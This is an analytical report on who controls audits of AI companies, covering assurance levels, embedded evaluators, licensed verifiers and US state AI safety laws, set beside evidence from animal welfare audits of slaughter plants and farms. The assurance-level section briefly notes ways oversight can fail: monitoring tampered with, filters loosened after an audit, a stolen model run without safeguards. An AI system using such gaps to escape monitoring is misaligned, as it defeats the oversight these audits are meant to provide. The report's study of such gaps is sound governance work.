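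Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law, partly because some ideas were too new for a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it as what the company is asking for.

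The leaked draft would itself be regulation and would block stricter state laws, whereas Malhotra and colleagues found in their experiments that voluntary programmes reduced people's support for regulation. The draft also isn't an example of an AI company citing its own safety framework as a reason to reject a law.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), continuing an essay begun earlier in the autumn. It takes up several of the same issues as the statement, though it isn't a direct reply. The essay calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, which Amodei presents as showing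 that the company believes in them. He also warned that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Amodei thinks a reputation for safety increases the pressure on other companies, whereas Farm Forward thinks a welfare label relieves it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is Amodei's own recollection, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei also admits that the approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

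So far, safety frameworks have not removed the demand for AI laws. California and New York have passed such laws, and Stanton reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have joined calls for a federal bill after voters showed in the midterms that they were unhappy about AI. The demand might have been stronger without the frameworks, but nobody has repeated Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with AI companies' promises.

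Private rules could also weaken government in a way that opinion polls wouldn't detect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurers as private regulators of AI, warns that effective private regulation could keep governments from building up their own expertise. It also says that private rules can work better when companies expect the government to step in if the rules fail. If so, a company's framework that persuaded lawmakers not to step in would also remove one of the company's reasons for following it.

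## The view that audits work only when outsiders control them

Bollard thinks welfare schemes need more audits, and Farm Forward thinks audits mostly help the industry. A third view is that private audits can work if the firm doesn't control the auditor. On this view, the firm must not choose, pay or dismiss the auditor or suppress the findings, and it must face consequences if it fails.

The American egg scheme only partly meets this test, because the egg farmers' trade body approves the auditors and keeps each audit private unless the producer agrees to release it. A producer that fails can still lose the scheme's logo, a penalty AI companies don't face because they have no such logo.

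Most of the evidence for this view comes from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the top ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that AI companies can now shop around in the same way. Ratings are only one case, and the crisis had other causes. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives more direct evidence.

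Banning payment for favourable results wouldn't be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an auditor on a flat fee may still expect to lose future work or access if they write a harsh report.

An independent auditor also needs to see the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe what happened when Michigan's Auditor General asked the state's unemployment agency for data on its algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide complete, credible answers in time. The Auditor General didn't need the agency's business, but the inadequate answers still weakened the audits.

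### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to state how much confidence readers can place in an audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how long the audit lasts, how much the auditors see and how far they rely on what the company tells them. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, so they could gain from a larger market for audits.

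Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't help anyone make a pathogen, because classifiers block such requests.

At level 1 (limited assurance), an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. They question the model much as an outside software developer would, but they can also switch off the classifiers, compare several versions of the model and read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards and lets them interview key staff. The auditor could discover through standard tests that the chatbot gives dangerous answers, but couldn't tell whether the company's researchers also use a version without classifiers, because the auditor relies mostly on what the company says about anything outside the system being tested.

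Level 2 (moderate assurance) takes months at least. Auditors get partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of release decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They might find that the company reported only its best results, or that it released the model before its own rules allowed. They could still miss a deliberate cover-up or problems in records outside their sample.

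A Level 3 (high assurance) audit lasts for years. The auditor has full access to every model, can examine any decision, and follows training and releases as they happen. The auditor would probably notice a large undisclosed training run by accounting for the company's computing power, but could still miss sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring.

At level 4 (very high assurance), auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. Several independently selected teams inspect its buildings at short notice, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

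United Egg Producers audits every barn before a company can join. A level 1 AI audit is more like an audit of one barn that everyone agreed on beforehand. It can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", where the auditor is right about the thing they examined but wrong about the company. The public chatbot may be well protected while a version for one business customer has weaker safeguards. Staff may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without safeguards, even if the product is secure.

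The paper very roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. It recommends level 1 for all developers of the most capable AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

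Companies also lose control over the auditor as the levels rise. At level 1, the auditor has to disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. At level 3, the auditor's money must come from someone other than the company, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit. Under this plan, companies could pay their own auditors until audits became much more intrusive than they are now.

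A regulator could choose and pay auditors before the technology is ready, though, even if they ran only level 1 tests. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they also call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client are harder to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. An audit firm that worked only for leading AI developers and charged them equal fees would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15 percent. The Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers with published frameworks. If each hired one audit firm, only one firm could have seven clients, and the others would exceed the limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit, or having audit firms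 also work for smaller AI companies or do other kinds of work. But an auditor that also sells advice to an AI company has more business to lose.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and both Brundage and Chowdhury. They set five minimum conditions:

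- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it and never make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control, and discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with expertise in different risks. They are free to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
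- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and can make them only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and their funding continues even if the company dislikes the results.
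- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. There are exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Few of the farm audits described earlier would meet the letter's conditions, though the letter doesn't mention farms. For instance, RSPCA Assured keeps each farm's report confidential, and farms in the FARM dairy programme get at least 60 days' notice before its third-party verifiers visit.

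The conditions cover how a company might silence an evaluator more thoroughly than how it chooses one. The company still decides which organisations to let in, and may pay them as long as the amount doesn't depend on what they find. An evaluator who expects another company to invite them next year may soften a report even if no one threatens or sues them. The promise of continued funding would help, but the signers don't say who should provide it.

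The signers also don't ask for any penalty when an evaluator finds a serious problem. Publishing the finding could be a heavy penalty for a company like Anthropic, which attracts customers and staff partly through its reputation for safety, but it would be a lighter one for a company without that reputation.

The signers describe embedding as an addition to other oversight, and point to an existing standard for evaluators, AEF-1, as a first step toward uniform conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made agreements with METR and other evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues, including Chowdhury, worry that embedding will make it normal for companies to set the terms of evaluation. Someone could hold both positions by accepting embedded evaluators for now while wanting a law that takes the choice away from the company.

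### Licensed verifiers and a shared fund

Several American states are planning to license independent verification organisations to assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. The nearest equivalent in a welfare scheme would be a certification body, and whoever issued the licences would have a role similar to that of UKAS in Britain.

The laws so far create verifiers but little work for them. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any AI company to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

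Connecticut's incentive could draw companies in, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable, since an easy pass would help a company defend itself in court. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Farm Forward makes the same complaint about labels. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would also shield verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This might bring more organisations into the market, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

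Kalkar and colleagues find several other weaknesses in the plans for verifiers:

- **Access.** AI companies have reportedly limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time. A verifier who sees only what the company offers can't do much more than approve its claims.
- **Narrow aims.** Most of the proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need a verifier.
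- **A small circle of experts.** Many evaluators share social networks and ideas about risk with the staff of AI companies. CDT's researchers, whom Kalkar and colleagues quote, fear an ideological "monoculture".
- **Missing institutions.** Nobody has yet agreed on how to certify AI evaluators, and few methods have been properly validated.

Shared ideas between evaluators and companies are harder to deal with than financial ties. If a regulator chose an evaluator at random and paid them from public funds, the evaluator might still overlook the same dangers as the company's staff because both trained in the same places. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition about differing viewpoints would help only if companies invited people who disagreed with them.

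Kalkar and colleagues propose paying verifiers from a compulsory fund. AI companies would pay into it in advance, with fees that depend partly on the work involved. In their example, an administrator governed by neither the companies nor the verifiers would invite bids to evaluate a tutoring app built on a large AI model. Each bidder would set out the question, the methods and the evidence it needed. The administrator would check bidders' competence in both AI and education before comparing costs, and would divide the work if several qualified.

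The app's maker could object to a verifier only by showing a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. If the maker refused to hand over data, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. A verifier who still lacked the data could report that there wasn't enough evidence, so the maker couldn't pass by withholding it. The verifier would be paid for each completed stage of work, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults. A separate oversight body would review some evaluations and could take away a verifier's licence.

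The plan borrows from existing systems. Public companies pay compulsory fees to fund the American body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their trials. In both cases, the industry helps pay for its own oversight without hiring the overseers. The AI version might still not work, because most of its institutions would have to be built from scratch.

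The speed of model releases could be a bigger difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues say leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, and want each finding to apply only to the version the verifier tested. If bidding, arguments over access and testing took three months, the company might have replaced the model before the result came out. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews with continuous monitoring, and withdraw a finding when the system changed too much. This would keep the results current, but the auditor would have a long relationship with the company, which could weaken the auditor's independence in a different way.

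Under the fund, a company that failed verification would face no automatic consequences. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to supply evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to respond. This protects verifiers from pressure over the outcome of a single report, but somebody else must be willing to act on their findings.

Government control can leave gaps too. A presidential order of June 2026 set up voluntary, classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't take money from the developers they would assess. But the centres work for some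 of the agencies that run the tests, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require very similar disclosures. Most of their rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or their compliance, except in good faith.

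Only Illinois requires an independent audit. The table shows who would control the checks in each state. It is based mainly on comparisons by three law firms: Wilson Sonsini (2026), Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
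| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who picks the auditor | Nobody: no audit duty | Nobody: no audit duty | The company |
| Who sees the findings | The public sees the company's own framework and model reports; the state also gets internal-use risk assessments | As in California | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report for the public and the state |
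| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What follows a failure | The attorney general can seek civil penalties | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | As in New York, including for skipping the audit |

**California and New York** rely on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's law trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they know the most about their systems, and it gives government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. The evidence companies disclose can then guide later laws.

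Without an audit, the government has far fewer ways to check a company's claim that it followed its published framework. Officials have to notice a problem in the company's own documents, hear about it from staff or wait for an incident. The Carnegie report calls California's law a first step and acknowledges that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how small the field is.

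Illinois goes further but leaves the company with a good deal of control. Under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company hires an auditor each year. The auditor must have expertise in AI safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that a similar rule improved financial audits.

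The audit rules allow a company to replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, as a bank could do with a rating agency before 2008. The ban on paying for results therefore removes the crudest kind of pressure, but auditors can still lose a client by being strict, which is the pressure that worries Brundage and colleagues.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions make sense when a stolen document could help a rival or an attacker. But under the audit rules, nobody has the job of settling disputes about what the auditor needs to see. Kalkar and colleagues would give that job to an arbitrator.

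The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions where it can. The public will learn more than egg buyers can learn from a carton. But the company may make the same redactions when officials ask to see the report, so even the state may not see everything the auditor wrote.

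The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law tells companies what subjects the framework must cover but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets a low standard and meets it can get a clean report. If it weakens the framework significantly, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could see the change, but the auditor would then test the company against the weaker version.

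A bad report doesn't automatically stop a company from training or releasing a model. The attorney general would have to bring a civil action, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. That is just under 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues give as their lowest estimate for a level 2 audit, so the first fine alone might not justify paying for a thorough audit. But a later violation could cost up to $3 million, and skipping a legally required audit would look bad to customers and investors.

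Audit reports could also create legal risks for companies. Cooley warns that regulators may use a report as a roadmap, and that its findings could serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit before the law requires an audit, much as Ohio State University Extension suggests trial audits to farmers. A trial audit could lead a company to fix real problems, or teach it what the auditor will look for.

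Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that it covers what matters. CDT points to New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. Anthropic has already had this problem with its quick tests of biological knowledge, and an independent auditor using the same tests would learn no more than Anthropic did.

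Federal rules could also change who controls the Illinois audit. Wilson Sonsini says that a company could instead follow a federal standard that the state had designated as equivalent, including in its independent audit requirements, and that failing to meet that standard would violate the Illinois law. One candidate is the FRONTIER AI Act. Under the bill as introduced in July 2026, verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. Licensing would let the government exclude bad auditors, but a company that could choose among the licensed verifiers could still look for the most lenient one.

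## Where welfare audits improved conditions

Who controls an audit matters only if audits can change what firms do. Some of the strongest evidence that audits can do this comes from American beef slaughter plants, even though the auditors worked for a customer of the plants and followed guidelines from the meat industry's trade body.

### McDonald's and the beef plants

American slaughter plants normally stun cattle with a captive-bolt gun, which drives a metal bolt into the head and knocks the animal unconscious. If the shot fails, the animal stays conscious until a worker shoots it again. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) hired Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, to survey how plants handled and stunned animals. Only three of the ten beef plants she surveyed stunned at least 95 percent of their cattle with one shot. The plants knew she was coming,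 but *Welfare of cattle during slaughter and the prevention of nonambulatory (downer) cattle* (Grandin, 2001) reports that workers at one plant still paralysed bulls with an electric prod, and that one plant hung up a fully conscious animal to bleed.

Grandin turned the survey into a scoring system for the American Meat Institute, the packers' trade body. An auditor watches 100 animals, or fewer at slow plants, and answers the same yes-or-no questions about each one. Grandin (2006), in *Progress and Challenges in Animal Handling and Slaughter in the U.S*, gives the five measures and their pass marks:

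- At least 95 percent of cattle must lose consciousness from one shot. Plants that stun pigs electrically must place the electrodes correctly on 99 percent.
- Every animal must be unconscious before workers hoist it.
- No more than 3 percent of cattle may moo or bellow on the way to stunning or during it, or 5 percent if a device holds the head.
- No more than 1 percent of animals may fall.
- Workers may use an electric prod on no more than 25 percent.

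A plant must pass on all five scored measures. Some acts of abuse, such as beating an animal or dragging one that can't walk, mean the plant fails regardless of its scores.

Counting the cattle that vocalise can reveal several faults, because cattle bellow when a worker overuses the prod, when they slip and when a stunning shot misses. Grandin watched 1,125 cattle at six plants and heard 112 of them vocalise. In all but two cases, she could see something that would have hurt or frightened the animal.

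The trade body published its guidelines in 1997. Warrick's *They Die Piece by Piece* (2001) reports that McDonald's began auditing its suppliers against them in 1999, after animal rights groups organised boycotts over the mistreatment of livestock. It used its own food safety auditors, whom Grandin had trained. Plant managers didn't take the audits seriously until McDonald's removed a very large plant from its list of approved suppliers. According to *Assessing the state of the cattle slaughter industry*, a news report from the American Veterinary Medical Association, plants that failed faced a suspension of 30 or 60 days or permanent removal, which could cost a large supplier millions of dollars a year. McDonald's bought beef from about 90 percent of the country's large and medium-sized plants, so most of the industry had a reason to pay attention.

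Scores then rose sharply. The table combines Grandin's figures for 1996 to 2003 with 2010 results from *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements* (Grandin 2012).

| Beef plants | 1996 | 1999 | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants scored for stunning | 10 | 41 | 50 | 30 |
| Plants that stunned at least 95% of cattle with one shot | 30% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Average share of cattle stunned with one shot | 89.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% | Not given |
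| Share stunned with one shot at the worst plant | 80% | 84% | 92% | At least 95% |

Most of the fixes were cheap. Plants serviced their stun guns, trained workers and put non-slip flooring in the stunning box, usually for between $200 and $3,000. They also removed things that frightened cattle. At one plant, 8 percent of the cattle bellowed until someone put a lamp over a dark entrance, and then none did. Only two of 74 beef and pork plants had to buy major equipment. Some plants kept failing because the manager made little effort, and passed once the company replaced the manager.

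### What else could explain the better scores

The 1996 sample was small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If 90 percent of plants could have passed that year, a random sample of ten would have included three or fewer passing plants about once in 100,000 tries.

A difference between the samples is more plausible, because the published figures for 1996 and 1999 cover different sets of plants. The 1996 USDA survey selected plants at random. The 1999 audits covered mainly plants that supplied McDonald's, which may have been better to begin with.

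The 1999 figures also need care, because at least one plant that failed early in the year must have received a new score or dropped out of the data. *Improvements in Handling and Stunning of Beef Cattle in Slaughter for 1999* (Grandin, 1999) reports that 74 percent of 19 plants (14) passed the stunning audit in the first half of the year, and 90 percent of 41 plants (37) passed over the whole year. The number of passes therefore rose by 23, while the number of plants rose by only 22. Two plants scored below 80 percent in the first half, but the lowest score for the full year is 84 percent.

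Either explanation would fit with pressure from McDonald's, since some plants improved after a suspension and at least one lost its place on the list. Cattle were treated better at plants that fixed their stun guns, but a plant that lost McDonald's as a customer may have carried on as before and sold its beef elsewhere. Both figures are far above 30 percent, though the 74 percent is probably closer to what auditors found on their first visits and the 90 percent to how approved suppliers performed by the end of the year.

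Other discrepancies matter less. Grandin's reports put the average share of cattle that vocalised in 1996 between 7.7 and 12 percent, depending on the plants included, but all put the 1999 figure below 3 percent. *Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2005) gives the same four stunning averages twice, once for four different years and once for plants running at different speeds. One of these lists is probably a copying error, so the pass rates are more reliable evidence of the trend.

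Plants that joined the restaurants' audit system late are closer to a comparison group. Four new beef plants entered in 2002, and three failed. One stunned only 19 percent of its cattle with the first shot, because it had a broken stun gun and an untrained operator. If the whole industry had been improving for other reasons, these plants should have done better. But four is a small sample, and these plants may have been unusual.

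**Government enforcement** also became stricter. In January 2001, the USDA ordered a review of 100 slaughterhouses and reminded its 7,600 inspectors of their duty to enforce the humane handling law, as Warrick reported. In 2002 it hired 18 vets whose main job was to enforce that law. In a 2012 paper, Grandin credits both the audits and the inspectors. But most of the improvement in stunning had happened by the end of 1999, so stricter enforcement better explains why scores stayed high than why they rose.

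Grandin's role is another reason for caution, because she had a professional interest in showing that the system worked. She devised the scoring system, wrote the trade body's guidelines, trained the auditors, advised McDonald's, visited 27 of the 41 plants herself in 1999 and published the results. But yes-or-no scoring leaves less room for bias than general impressions do, and she also published unflattering results, such as those of the late joiners. By 2010, third-party auditors were collecting at least some of the data.

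Pig stunning hardly changed at first. Nine of the ten pork plants sampled in 1996 made every pig unconscious before hoisting it, as did 17 of 19 in 1999. So few plants failed in either year that these samples couldn't have shown a modest change. Electrode placement, a separate measure, improved slowly. Six of eight plants met the standard in 1996, 79 percent did in 1999 and 91 percent in 2003. Handling seems to have improved more. In 1996 pigs squealed so constantly that Grandin couldn't score them, but *1999 Audits of Stunning and Handling* (Grandin, 2000) describes four plants out of 11 where the stunning area was quiet more than 30 percent of the time. Audits may have helped cattle more because many beef plants had a serious fault that was easy to fix.

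### What happens when the auditor leaves

Plants knew about the audits in advance in both 1996 and 1999, so advance notice can't explain the rise in scores, but it may have made all the scores higher than they would have been on an ordinary day. The audits were also short. The fastest plants killed 390 cattle an hour, so 100 cattle passed the auditor in about 15 minutes. A plant running at that speed could pass even if 19 cattle an hour had to be shot more than once.

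Workers can also improve a score without treating animals better. Grandin saw some of them beat stubborn animals to avoid using the electric prod, because prod use would have counted against the plant. For this reason, the guidelines allow prods on up to 25 percent of animals.

Remote video auditing deals with some of these problems. By 2012, 23 plants had installed cameras, and outside auditors watched the footage over the internet and scored it at random times, so workers couldn't prepare for an inspection. Grandin's paper doesn't compare scores from before and after installation, so it doesn't show how much the cameras changed everyday handling. Auditors also see only the areas where the plant has put cameras.

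### Feather loss on British egg farms

Hens that live outside cages often peck out one another's feathers, which is painful and can leave bare patches of skin. In 2011 the RSPCA's scheme, then called Freedom Food, and the organic scheme of the Soil Association, another British charity, added feather loss to their yearly audits. Assessors examined 50 hens from the oldest flock on each farm. *Animal welfare initiatives improve feather cover of cage-free laying hens* (Mullan, Szmaragd and colleagues, 2016) compares the results from 830 farms in the first year with those from 743 farms in the second.

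| Share of hens | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any feather loss on the head and neck | 31.8% | 20.8% |
| Moderate or severe loss on the head and neck | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Any feather loss on the back and vent | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Moderate or severe loss on the back and vent | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Deaths in the farm's previous flock | 7.2% | 9.1% |

Feather loss also fell on the 329 farms that assessors scored in both years, so it didn't fall simply because different farms took part. Partway through the first year, assessors started to include the vent, the area under the tail, in their scoring. This doesn't explain the fall either, because it would have made later scores worse if it had any effect.

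Unlike McDonald's audits, these had no pass mark, so they could not fail a farm for feather loss. Sampling 50 hens per flock is enough to estimate feather loss across hundreds of farms, but not to judge a single flock. If 30 percent of a flock had bare patches, a sample of 50 could easily give a figure anywhere from 17 to 43 percent. The schemes trained assessors to discuss the results in ways that would motivate farmers. Farmers could eventually see how their flock compared with others, and assessors offered advice to those with the worst results.

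It's much less clear that the audits caused the improvement. Mullan and colleagues had no comparison group of farms without the new audits. Meanwhile, egg companies were monitoring feathers themselves, researchers were promoting 46 ways to reduce pecking, and the government planned to ban beak trimming in 2016. Farmers trim hens' beaks to limit the damage from pecking, so under a ban they would have needed other ways to control it.

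In an earlier trial that Mullan and colleagues describe, researchers helped the farmers of 53 flocks choose and carry out measures against pecking. These flocks had significantly less feather damage than 47 comparison flocks. This is good evidence that the advice works when farmers follow it, but it doesn't show that an audit makes them follow it. In the study of the two schemes, 59 percent of 662 farmers said they had made changes for the hens' welfare. Only one kind of change, adding things such as objects to peck to the hen house, predicted less feather loss, and only on the head and neck. With so many kinds of change to test, this result could be due to chance.

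Five of the eight researchers worked for the RSPCA or the Soil Association, which own the schemes, and the schemes' assessors collected the data. An assessor who has urged a farmer to improve may be inclined to see improvement the next year. Training and a three-point scale with a written protocol would have limited this bias but couldn't rule it out.

The rise in deaths is harder to interpret. It comes from farmers' own records of the flock before the one assessors examined, so it doesn't show whether the hens with better feathers were more likely to die. Deaths could also improve the feather scores if the most badly pecked hens died before the audit, but this effect would be small. If 33 of every 100 hens had feather loss and two more of them died, 31 of the remaining 98 would still have it. That is about 32 percent, well above the 23 percent assessors found on the back and vent.

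### Government inspections of certified farms

British government inspectors visit about 1 percent of livestock farms a year, so researchers can compare members of welfare schemes with other farmers using results that the schemes didn't produce. *Farm membership of voluntary welfare schemes results in better compliance* (Clark, Crump and colleagues, 2016) matches membership records with 54,201 inspections between 2007 and 2013 and reports that about 90 percent of scheme members passed, compared with 80 percent of other farmers.

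The table shows the raw results for farm assurance schemes, including Red Tractor. Government codes give advice that goes beyond the law, so a farm can pass without fully following them.

| Result of the inspection | Members | Not known to be members |
|---|---|---|
| Met the law and the code | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Met the law but not the code | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Broke the law, no suffering seen | 8.3% | 17.9% |
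| Broke the law, suffering seen | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Number of inspections | 14,097 | 40,104 |

Scheme members were less than half as likely as other farms to break the law without visible suffering, but only a third less likely to have visibly suffering animals. When inspectors found a breach, it involved suffering 27 percent of the time on members' farms, compared with 20 percent on other farms. Membership therefore seems to be linked more strongly to fewer breaches of the kind a checklist catches easily than to fewer of the worst cases. Clark and colleagues write in their discussion that less than 2 percent of inspections of scheme members found suffering, but their table supports this only for organic schemes and for herd health schemes, in which farmers pay for disease testing or similar services.

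Some of the overall gap comes from which farms the inspectors visited and why. Members' odds of breaking the law were 56 percent lower than other farms' in the raw figures, and 43 percent lower after Clark and colleagues adjusted for the reason for the visit, the species, the size of the herd or flock and other differences. But some schemes didn't share their records, so their members were counted in the comparison group, which probably made the gap look smaller.

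*Associations between membership of farm assurance and organic certification schemes and compliance* (KilBride, Mason and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in earlier inspections. The research report behind the study, *Does membership of a Farm Assurance Scheme affect compliance*, published by Defra, the British farming ministry, gives separate results for farms that inspectors chose at random. Inspectors found breaches in 14 of 644 inspections (2.2 percent) at farms in assurance schemes and in 86 of 608 (14.1 percent) at uncertified farms. This comparison is fairer than one that includes visits prompted by complaints, and it shows a wider gap.

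But inspectors learn little about the worst cases from random visits, because they hardly ever find them that way. In Clark and colleagues' data, only six of 4,747 random inspections found suffering. About 90 percent of the inspections that found it were complaint or targeted visits, which inspectors usually make because they already suspect a problem.

### Good farms may be more likely to join

The Defra report warns that the gap might only reflect which farmers join. It says the results "do not indicate" that membership improves welfare, and asks readers to describe them as showing greater compliance with the law rather than better welfare. It notes that a farm with caged hens and one without cages can both get the top score.

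Clark and colleagues found that farms in more than one type of scheme did even better. Each scheme may add something, but the keenest farmers may also join the most schemes. Herd health schemes help separate these explanations because they mostly sell disease tests and don't audit farms against a welfare standard. Their members still had 45 percent lower odds of breaking the law than other farms, about the same reduction as for farm assurance members. This suggests that the type of farmer explains part of the gap. The evidence is limited because 61 percent of herd health members also belonged to a farm assurance scheme, and disease testing may itself improve animals' health.

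The Defra report proposes a better test that follows farms as they join and leave schemes. If breaches became less common after farms joined and more common after they left, the scheme would be a much more likely cause. *On-farm Animal Welfare Assessments and Audits in the UK*, a review of the British schemes, called the evidence that they actively improve welfare "not compelling", though it noted less lameness on farms in the Soil Association's organic scheme.

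Clark and colleagues thought that licensing every livestock farm and inspecting it each year might raise compliance further. But they warned that farmers might hide animals in poor condition, for instance by moving them to other land before a planned visit. Recorded compliance would then improve while the worst-off animals became harder to find. Farmers who need a licence to stay in business have a stronger reason to cheat than those in a voluntary scheme, who can leave if the standard is too demanding.

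Since 2012, the government has counted membership as a sign of lower risk when choosing which farms to inspect, a use of the findings that doesn't depend on why members do better. This sends inspectors to the farms most likely to break the law, but certified farms get fewer outside checks, so the government could take longer to notice if a scheme became lax. Clark and colleagues therefore consider it vital to keep some random inspections.

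### Official and private inspectors in Sweden

Swedish dairy farms are visited by both government and private inspectors. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* (Lundmark Hedman, Hultgren and colleagues, 2018) compares official inspections in one county with those for Arlagården, the standard that the dairy company Arla sets for its suppliers. Officials found at least one fault in 58 percent of 599 cases, and Arla's inspectors did in 51 percent of 665. Arla's inspectors announced their visits and officials usually didn't, so private inspectors can find many faults even when farmers have had time to prepare. The rates don't show which inspectors were stricter, because the two groups checked different rules.

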